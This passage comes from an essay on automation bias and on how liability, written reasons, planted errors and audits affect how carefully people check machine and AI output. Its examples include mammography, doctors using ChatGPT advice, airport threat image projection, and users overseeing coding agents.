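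The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though they thought the aid less reliable than it was. Overall, students with the aid still responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. A reviewer can therefore do better work with a machine and still miss errors that someone working alone would have caught.

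Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, used a similar task to test whether accountability helps. They told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance, accuracy, speed or joystick work afterwards, depending on the group. Those who had to justify their overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for speed or joystick work did not have the same benefit, so an employer that holds reviewers to account for their speed has little reason to expect better checking.

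The students expected to explain themselves within the hour to someone who had watched them. A doctor rarely has to explain a decision, and when it happens it might be years later. The experiment shows that accountability can reduce automation bias under favorable conditions, which lawsuits may not provide.

An earlier experiment with professional pilots was less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had them fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and told some of them that they would be accountable for their performance. Telling them this made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

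Those pilots may have been more conscientious to begin with, in which case a new legal duty would not make other pilots as conscientious. Professional pilots may also feel so accountable already that an experimenter's instruction adds little. If so, a stricter standard would change the behavior of doctors and lawyers less than that of students.

### Answering for what, and to whom

Lerner and Tetlock's *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999) reviews research on when accountability improves judgment, and distinguishes answering for an outcome from answering for the process that led to it. Someone who expects questions about the process has a reason to consider evidence on both sides, because any of it might come up. Being held to account only for the outcome, which depends partly on luck, may instead make people more stressed and more attached to a decision they have already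 made.

The effect of accountability also depends on whether people know what their audience thinks. If they do, the easiest course is to adopt that view, but otherwise they have to anticipate objections, which makes them examine their own reasoning. This works best before they have committed themselves, because afterwards they tend to defend what they did. Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice". He said people also need to respect the audience they will answer to.

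Negligence law meets some of these conditions. Reviewers know before they decide that somebody might sue, and courts judge their conduct rather than blaming them just for a bad result. But people normally sue only after a bad result, so reviewers may feel that the law holds them accountable for outcomes. Commitment can also be a problem when a rule lets people contest a decision. If a bank asks the employee who refused a loan to reconsider it, that employee has an earlier decision to defend, which a colleague would not have.

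The reviewer may also know roughly what the audience thinks. Tacconelli and colleagues note that mock jurors in American experiments tended to blame doctors for rejecting AI advice. The easiest course for a doctor who fears a jury is therefore to agree with the AI.

Accountability can also make people ignore good advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants classified images, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. Some had reason to care how they would look to others, although pay depended only on correct final answers. This group followed the AI less often than the rest and got fewer answers right. Concern about how a decision will look may lead reviewers to reject correct advice to seem independent, or to accept wrong advice for fear of a jury, without helping them tell which advice is correct.

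### How radiologists respond to a wrong suggestion

The size of the problem is clearest in radiology. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed they were seeing suggestions from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

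| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the machine's suggestion was wrong. This makes it harder to say what a competent radiologist would have done. A defendant could argue that most competent colleagues shown the same suggestion would have made the same mistake. The patient's expert could answer that a competent radiologist would have formed a view before looking at the suggestion. A court would have to decide which comparison to make.

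The figures do not predict how often radiologists make such mistakes at work, because a product that was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms would be unusually poor, and nobody's health depended on the ratings in the experiment. Dratsch suggested to RSNA, a radiologists' society, that making users feel accountable for their decisions could reduce automation bias, but his experiment did not test that.

An older British study used real computer-aided detection (CAD). Fifty readers, including radiologists and other breast specialists, assessed 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, with and without the ImageChecker system. According to AuntMinnieEurope, CAD had no net effect on how many cancers they detected, but Eugenio Alberdi and his colleagues found that it had shifted readers' decisions in both directions. Readers were less likely to recall a woman for more tests when the software had marked nothing,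 whether or not she had cancer, and more likely to recall her when it had marked a harmless area. Readers who were better at recognizing cancer without CAD were less likely to change their answers because of wrong marks.

Alberdi's team also read the readers' notes on the cancer cases. In 13.5 percent of the recalls, the reader had recalled the woman because of something other than the cancer. A study that counted only recalls would have scored these as successes. They would probably never come up in court, because a woman whose cancer is found in time has no injury to sue over.

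Neither study varied what the readers were accountable for. They show how much checking could improve, and that readers can pay too little attention to unmarked images, much as hiring managers did to candidates marked red in the UK regulator's case study. The pattern is similar outside radiology. In a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, described in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, diagnoses were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice. The same review reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

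### Telling doctors that they are responsible

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned reviewers to different legal standards and counted the machine errors they caught. The closest is Liu and Wu's *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026). Its results cover 96 licensed doctors in China, 24 in each of four groups. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases, saw ChatGPT's diagnosis and reasons, and could change their own answer if it differed from ChatGPT's.

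One group read that the doctor was fully responsible for the diagnosis, and another that the doctor and the AI's developer shared responsibility equally. For a third, which Liu and Wu call the dynamic group, the software mentioned responsibility whenever the doctor and the AI disagreed. The control group received no instructions about responsibility.

| Group | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
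| Control | 59.2% |
| Doctor fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% |
| Reminders at points of disagreement | 71.7% |

Telling doctors that they were fully responsible made almost no difference. Liu and Wu take this to mean that liability pressure alone may not overcome automation bias. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. The study had so few doctors that the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 10. Doctors in the control group probably assumed that they were responsible for their own diagnoses, so the other group may have learned nothing new from the statement. The patients were invented, so no doctor could be sued. The lower score in the equal-responsibility group could also be due to chance, though doctors in that group were clearly worse at judging how confident to be.

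The reminders had a larger effect, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But Liu and Wu do not report separate results for cases in which the AI was wrong. The doctors who received reminders changed their answers more often than the control group, so they may have done better mainly by accepting correct advice. The equal-responsibility group also changed its answers more often than the control group but finished 22 points behind the reminder group, which suggests that the reminders helped doctors choose which answers to change. A prompt to think again that didn't mention responsibility might have worked just as well.

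This kind of reminder does not address mistakes that the doctor and the AI both make. When the two agreed, the software moved straight to the next case without prompting the doctor to reconsider.

All the doctors committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment with paid workers, used the same order because it shows when advice changes a decision. If a worker sees the recommendation first and agrees with it, nobody can tell whether the worker would have reached the same answer alone. A hospital that recorded its doctors' first and final diagnoses would have much better evidence of review than one that kept only the signed report.

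### Having to write down a reason

Courts and regulators often ask reviewers to record why they agreed with a machine. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested whether writing a reason changes the decision. Students in a data science course at an American university wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight revisions to each. The researchers had designed four to be sound. The other four were flawed: one cited a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one proposed irrelevant data, one misinterpreted possible results, and one recommended an unsuitable structure.

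Sixty-five students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while 64 also had to write a brief reason each time. The first group accepted 65 percent of the flawed suggestions, and the group that wrote reasons accepted 41 percent. The second group was no more suspicious of the sound suggestions, accepting 86 percent of them compared with 81 percent in the first group, a difference that could be due to chance.

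Many of the reasons were poor. Students justified accepting flawed suggestions with phrases such as "stronger evidence" and "worth adding". Some rejected all the flawed suggestions with the same words, "Not really necessary". Ten of the 64 students accepted all eight suggestions despite having to justify each one. They took a median of about two minutes over their decisions, compared with almost five for the rest of their group.

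A court that read only the written reasons would therefore learn little about how well each student had checked. A student who wrote "Not really necessary" four times made four correct decisions, and might have thought carefully or not at all. The requirement still reduced errors across the group, so a duty to write reasons can make reviewers more careful overall even when the records are weak evidence about any one of them.

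The survey was anonymous, so students did not have to fear consequences for a bad answer. Writing down reasons can evidently improve checking even without the threat of liability. It may not work as well when people write with a lawsuit in mind, especially if a hospital's lawyers supply standard wording.

The cost also depends on how often the machine is wrong. Among students who did not accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions was about three minutes longer with written reasons, or roughly 22 seconds per suggestion. Half of the suggestions were flawed, so a 24-point fall in acceptance prevented about one error for every eight suggestions:

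1 / (0.5 × 0.24) ≈ 8.3 suggestions, or about 3 minutes of extra work

If only one suggestion in 100 were flawed and the effect stayed the same, preventing one error would take

1 / (0.01 × 0.24) ≈ 417 suggestions, or about 2.5 hours

Under Hand's formula, that could still be worthwhile for a drug dose but not for a comma. The effect would probably also shrink, because people who almost never see errors have little reason to keep looking for them.

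### What changed when patients could not sue

The effect of real liability is harder to study than the effect of an experimenter's instructions, because nearly all patients can sue. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) examines an exception in the US military. During the period it covers, active-duty service members could not sue for malpractice if military doctors treated them on a base, but they could sue if they went to a civilian hospital under contract with the military. Their family members could sue in either place.

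Military and civilian hospitals differ in ways besides liability, so Frakes and Gruber used patients who could always sue to allow for those differences. Suppose treating active-duty patients costs 11 percent less in military hospitals than in civilian ones, and treating family members costs 6 percent less. Liability cannot explain the 6 percent, since family members can sue in both places. The remaining 5 percentage points would be the estimated effect of immunity from lawsuits.

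Frakes and Gruber also used the closing of some base hospitals, which sent active-duty patients to places where they could sue. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) summarizes the results, which come from the records of nearly 12 million people covered by the military health system between 2003 and 2013. With either method, inpatient spending was about 5 percent lower when patients could not sue. These patients also had 22 percent less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients died or returned to the hospital more often, though they do not regard the health results as conclusive.

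This is strong evidence that liability changes what doctors do. Most of the change was in diagnosis, where doctors try to avoid missing something. Extra tests are a form of checking, but they also leave a record that a doctor can show a jury. If the tests had caught many serious errors, patients who could sue should have done better. The lack of a measurable benefit suggests that many of the tests protected doctors more than patients, although some may have had benefits that deaths and readmissions do not capture, such as less pain or an earlier diagnosis.

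The findings may not apply everywhere. Military doctors are more often salaried, so they may gain less from ordering tests, and active-duty patients are healthier than the general population. The study also compares liability with immunity, not a strict standard with a lenient one. Billing and treatment records show that a doctor ordered a scan, but not how long anyone spent studying it. If reviewers of machine output respond the same way, more liability should lead to more second opinions, repeat tests and other visible steps, but the study doesn't show whether they would also read the output more carefully.

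### Alerts, approvals and AI agents

Hospitals have long recorded how doctors respond to software that warns them about a prescription. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, examined 157,483 such alerts. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 52.6 percent of them, and the researchers judged about 53 percent of the overrides appropriate. The averages hide large differences between types of alert:

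| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |

Prescribers overrode allergy and kidney-function alerts almost equally often, but their overrides were usually right for allergies and usually wrong for kidney function. The override rate alone would not have shown this difference. The same law applied to both types of alert, so liability does not explain it. Prescribers may have known more about their patients' allergies, or found those alerts easier to check. A hospital could reduce bad overrides by showing the latest kidney test result beside the alert, without changing the standard of care.

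An override in these systems means ignoring a warning. AI agents carry out a series of actions on a computer, and the person approves the actions they propose. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examines how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

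Experienced users may be replacing routine approval with closer attention at important moments. They may also be letting more errors through and noticing only some of them, which a count of interruptions would not show. A mistake often harms these users themselves, at least at first, so their behavior is a poor guide to what people do when a mistake would hurt a stranger who could sue.

Experiments can measure missed errors because the researchers know the right answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which the model got wrong. Seeing the model's two most likely answers helped people considerably when the model was right but did not help them meaningfully when it was wrong. People who saw the model's answers adopted wrong ones more often than not. The same imbalance did not appear when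 people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. Hiding the machine's conclusion at first may therefore improve review more than warning the reviewer about liability.

A better display of the machine's work may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that uses a computer. With the usual display, a long list of the agent's steps with summaries, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built a display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A reviewer with that added confidence could honestly tell a court that the check had been thorough, even if it was no more accurate than before.

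## What kind of rule can tell checking from show?

A reviewer can honestly believe that a check was thorough when it would not have caught an error, so the reviewer's own account is weak evidence. Courts and regulators could rely instead on rules that are hard to satisfy without looking at the output. They could compare rules by asking what a reviewer who never looks would have to do to comply.

| What the rule requires | Cheapest way to comply without looking |
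|---|---|
| A signature or log entry | Click |
| Written reasons | Paste a standard sentence |
| A minimum time on each file | Leave the file open |
| A ceiling on daily volume | Approve the permitted number unread |
| A first judgment before seeing the machine's | Enter the most common answer every time |
| Few errors in a random sample of approvals | Approve everything and hope the machine is accurate |
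| A high score on planted errors | Reject everything, or learn to recognize the fakes |

Reviewers can easily fake signatures, log entries, standard reasons and minimum times, and they can stay under a workload ceiling without reading anything. Audits, planted errors and judgments recorded before the reviewer sees the machine's output make review harder to fake, because someone can compare the reviewer's answers with answers the reviewer could not see.

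### Planted errors in airport X-ray screening

Airport screeners examine X-ray images of thousands of bags and almost never see a real bomb, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely encounter. Many airports therefore plant images of fake weapons and bombs, a technique called threat image projection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it works:

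1. The software inserts an X-ray image of a prohibited item into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4 percent of bags.
2. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button.
3. The machine immediately displays whether it had planted a fake.
4. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the fake. If it had not, officers search the bag by hand or test it for explosives.
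5. The system records whether the screener found or missed each fake.

The idea predates airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to at least 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent mentioned similar suggestions for radar operators and factory inspectors.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets detailed rules for these systems, and the UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU. In the UK text as of January 2023, the software must vary where the fakes appear and give the screener no hint that one is coming. Each screener logs in with a unique identifier, and the system must be able to store individual results for at least 12 months. The regulator must regularly check that the fakes are realistic and the image library is up to date.

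Training screeners this way is optional under EU law. The January 2023 version on EUR-Lex (2023), the EU's legal database, lets screeners either spend at least six hours in every six months on classroom or computer-based training and tests, or train on the job with a library of at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threats. Either way, someone must evaluate each screener every six months and use the results to plan further training. Screeners must also requalify at least every three years by passing an image test and an evaluation of their work.

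Buser's team analyzed almost 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. Some fakes are much harder to spot than others, so the team measured the reliability of the scores, which is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between screeners rather than luck. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took an average of 125 images per screener. Reaching 0.8, the minimum the team recommended when a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining, took 214. The average screener saw 345 in six months.

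The scores became less informative over time. Once screeners were finding more than 90 percent of the fakes, they differed too little for the scores to tell them apart well. In the last six months, a screener had to see 324 images for the score to reach a reliability of 0.8, and 82 percent of screeners had not seen that many.

The researchers also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79 percent of those items, and those who were better at spotting fakes were also better at finding the real items. But screeners found a larger share of the fakes than of the real items, so a score of 90 percent probably overstates how many real weapons a screener would find. One reason may be that some fakes look artificial. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners considered about a third of the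 fakes unrealistic.

This is good evidence that planted errors can measure checking, but it isn't evidence that they improve it. Screeners found more of the fakes over the years, but they may have become more skilled or just seen the same images before, and the study had no comparison group working without fakes.

### How many planted errors are enough?

Telling a careful reviewer from a careless one takes far fewer planted errors than ranking screeners who are nearly all good. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 90 percent of errors and a careless one catches 50 percent. If an employer plants n errors, the chance that a reviewer catches exactly k of them is

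C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where p is the reviewer's catch rate and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k errors out of n. Adding up the chances of every passing score gives these results:

| Planted errors | Catches needed to pass | Careful reviewer fails | Careless reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 8.1% | 18.8% |
| 10 | 8 | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| 13 | 10 | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| 20 | 15 | 1.1% | 2.1% |

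A test needs at least 13 planted fakes to keep both kinds of mistake below 5 percent. The airport software planted a fake in about 3 percent of bags, so a screener would see 13 fakes in roughly 450 bags. Distinguishing a reviewer who catches 90 percent of fakes from one who catches 80 percent takes about ten times as many fakes.

The debt-collection firm Pressler and Pressler could have run such a test in a day by planting 13 faulty complaints among the 673 that Ralph Gulko reviewed. The result would have depended on the kind of fault. Gulko might have noticed a balance that differed between his two screens, but not one that was wrong on both. A score means little unless the planted errors resemble the ones the review is supposed to catch.

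A reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error, so the employer also has to count how many correct outputs the reviewer rejects. The airport in the study could not do this properly because its system recorded only the total number of bags that screeners rejected, and many of those were harmless but broke the rules on liquids or electronics.

Planting errors can also be dangerous. At an airport, the machine reveals the fake while the bag is still at the checkpoint. A hospital that planted a wrong drug dose would have to withdraw it before a nurse gave the drug. In hiring, it is also hard to plant an error that everyone would recognize as one.

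### Recording a first judgment

A rule could instead require reviewers to record their own answer before they see the machine's. Mock jurors judged a radiologist more leniently if the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments suggesting that answering first can also improve the decisions people make with software.

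The record shows what the reviewer contributed, and whether the reviewer switched to the machine's answer when the two differed. If the correct answer later becomes known, the employer can count how often a switch corrected a mistake and how often it introduced one.

A reviewer can easily fake one first judgment, but faking a thousand is harder. In the earlier example, software flagged 100 of 1,000 brain scans. A radiologist who typed "normal" every time without looking would still agree with the software on 900 scans, but the record would also show that this radiologist had never reported a bleed in a first judgment.

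The main drawback of requiring reviewers to judge every case before seeing the machine's answer is that it takes up the time the machine was supposed to save. A reviewer who needs five minutes to decide a case alone, and two minutes to check the machine's answer, would spend 83 hours on 1,000 cases instead of 33. Requiring a first judgment in one case out of 20 would add only two and a half hours. However, a reviewer who finds the machine's answer hidden knows that the case is a test, so the sample would measure how well the reviewer decides alone but not whether the reviewer pays attention when the answer is visible.

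Some work does not allow reviewers to record a judgment before seeing the machine's output. Nobody can write a 60-page brief just to check a machine's draft of it, and a driver cannot record a steering decision before the autopilot makes one. Where reviewers can judge first, some may reject a correct output because they have already committed to a different answer.

### Auditing what reviewers approved

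An organization can also draw a random sample of approved outputs and have someone other than the reviewer determine the right answers. Lawyers validate document searches in a similar way. This audit measures how many errors the reviewer missed, and because it uses real errors, nobody has to invent convincing fakes.

But real errors are rare. If one output in 200 is wrong, a reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors misses one error per 2,000 outputs, and a reviewer who catches 50 percent misses one per 400. In a sample of 400 approvals, an auditor would find no errors 82 percent of the time for the careful reviewer and 37 percent for the careless one. The auditor would need about 3,000 approvals to tell them apart as reliably as with ten planted errors.

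A company that sends a million letters a year can recheck 3,000 of them, because that is only 0.3 percent. For a reviewer who handles a few thousand cases a year, someone would need to redo most of the work. If the machine is very accurate, nearly every sample will be clean even if the reviewer reads nothing. The public might not mind, but the organization should not describe the clean sample as proof of human review.

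Reviewing a sample of decisions may not satisfy a person entitled to individual consideration, such as someone refused a loan, and the UK's data protection regulator does not accept spot checks. A human may also be involved for reasons other than accuracy. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) give the example of criminal sentencing, where respect for the defendant's dignity might justify keeping a human judge even if software predicted reoffending better. Counting errors cannot show whether a defendant received that respect.

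Cohen, Babic and Gerke (2023), in *How AI can Learn from the Law*, propose that human experts review an algorithm's decisions only on appeal. An organization could then audit a sample of all its decisions and individually review those that people object to. That would be practical at large volumes, but it leaves out people who don't know they have grounds to object. The expert hearing the appeal would also start from the machine's answer unless someone hid it.

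### Who should have to prove that review works?

Planted errors, first judgments and audits all need money and records that an individual reviewer rarely has. This is one reason to place the duty on the organization that uses the machine or the company that made it.

Green studied 41 policies and policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that they relied on people to oversee algorithms, which most research suggests people cannot do reliably, and that they gave agencies false confidence in bad software. He proposes that an agency should have to show that oversight works before relying on it. Researchers would test how ordinary people use the algorithm, then how the agency's staff use it. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if the results suggested that staff could oversee it and would make better decisions with it. The public or an elected body would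 also have to approve, and the agency would keep monitoring its use, for example by tracking how often staff override it.

One of Green's examples is a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the detectives, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green argues that the people who chose such a system were more responsible than the detectives who used it. His argument is persuasive about who should answer for buying the system, but the error rate is also a reason to expect a great deal of the detectives, because a match that is usually wrong needs thorough investigation.

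An agency could easily satisfy Green's rule with an experiment that overstates how well its reviewers catch errors. People who know that researchers are watching, and who see an error in every second case, will be more alert than an official who has spent three years approving outputs that are almost always right. Monitoring after adoption is therefore the more important part of his proposal, and planted errors would suit it better than override counts.

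Crootof and colleagues object that lawmakers often require a human without saying what the human is for. A person who corrects errors needs the power to change the result, while one who justifies the result needs to understand it but doesn't need that power. A "liability sponge", who is there to take the blame, needs neither. Crootof and colleagues want the law to name the role and then regulate the person, the machine and the workplace as one system.

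Crootof and colleagues take their model rules from industries where mistakes kill people. American railroad rules require designers of automatic train controls to allow for operators' limited ability to process information and to guard against over-reliance on the machine. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so they can later compare them with experience. A similar rule for hospital software would have applied to the Cerner screen on which Alexandria Booth signed 30 orders at once. Crootof and colleagues concede that such heavy regulation may cost too much where lives are not at stake.

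Other proposals change who pays. *Humans Outside the Loop* would shift liability from the reviewer to the people who create AI products. It argues that present law, including contracts that limit liability, shields these creators from the consequences of harm their products cause. If a company had to pay for every proven error, courts would not need to decide how closely the reviewer had looked, and a log entry would no longer serve as a defense. The company would also see errors from thousands of users and could fix a confusing screen. But it would still weigh the cost of better checking against only the claims it expected to pay.

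A safe harbor instead protects people who meet a stated condition. Crootof and colleagues suggest less regulatory scrutiny for a company that can defend its account of what the human does, and fines or a presumption of bad faith for one that refuses to give an honest account. A legislature could go further and protect reviewers from lawsuits if they followed a validated process. If the condition were only a written policy, organizations could meet it without doing any real review. A performance requirement, such as catching at least 10 of 13 planted errors every six months, would be much harder to fake. Injured people would lose less if the law protected only the reviewer and left the hospital or firm liable.

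### What moving the duty could lose

Validation favors large organizations. A hospital chain can run experiments on its radiologists, but a solo lawyer cannot. The lawyer may not need to, because looking up every citation takes less effort than proving that another process works. Poor test results, like archived mammography marks, could also help an injured person's lawyer, so organizations have a reason not to test unless the law protects the results.

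People try to raise a score when it affects them. Buser and colleagues report that some airports reward or penalize screeners for their results. This gives screeners a reason to look hard for weapons, but also to learn what the fakes look like. Airports can replace the images regularly and continue covert tests with real objects, but both cost money.

A validated process can also leave too little room for individual judgment. Crootof and colleagues cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly decided, against his orders, that a computer warning of American missiles was probably a false alarm. Tests with planted errors can include only errors that someone has thought of, so a reviewer may score well on every test and still follow the machine in a situation like Petrov's. Green would keep software out of some decisions for a related reason. He would give an algorithm, even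 an accurate one, a smaller role the more a decision depends on one person's circumstances.

Finally, the reviewer is sometimes the only person who can catch the error in time. George McGee could have braked before the stop sign, and a lawyer can look up a case before citing it. If only the manufacturer or employer had to pay, drivers and lawyers would have less reason to be careful. Green would reduce but not eliminate reviewers' accountability where the organization should not have used the algorithm at all, or where nobody could reasonably expect them to succeed. Under that approach, a lawyer would remain responsible for invented citations, but a reviewer whose employer allowed a few seconds per file would have a strong argument that the employer should be responsible for the errors.
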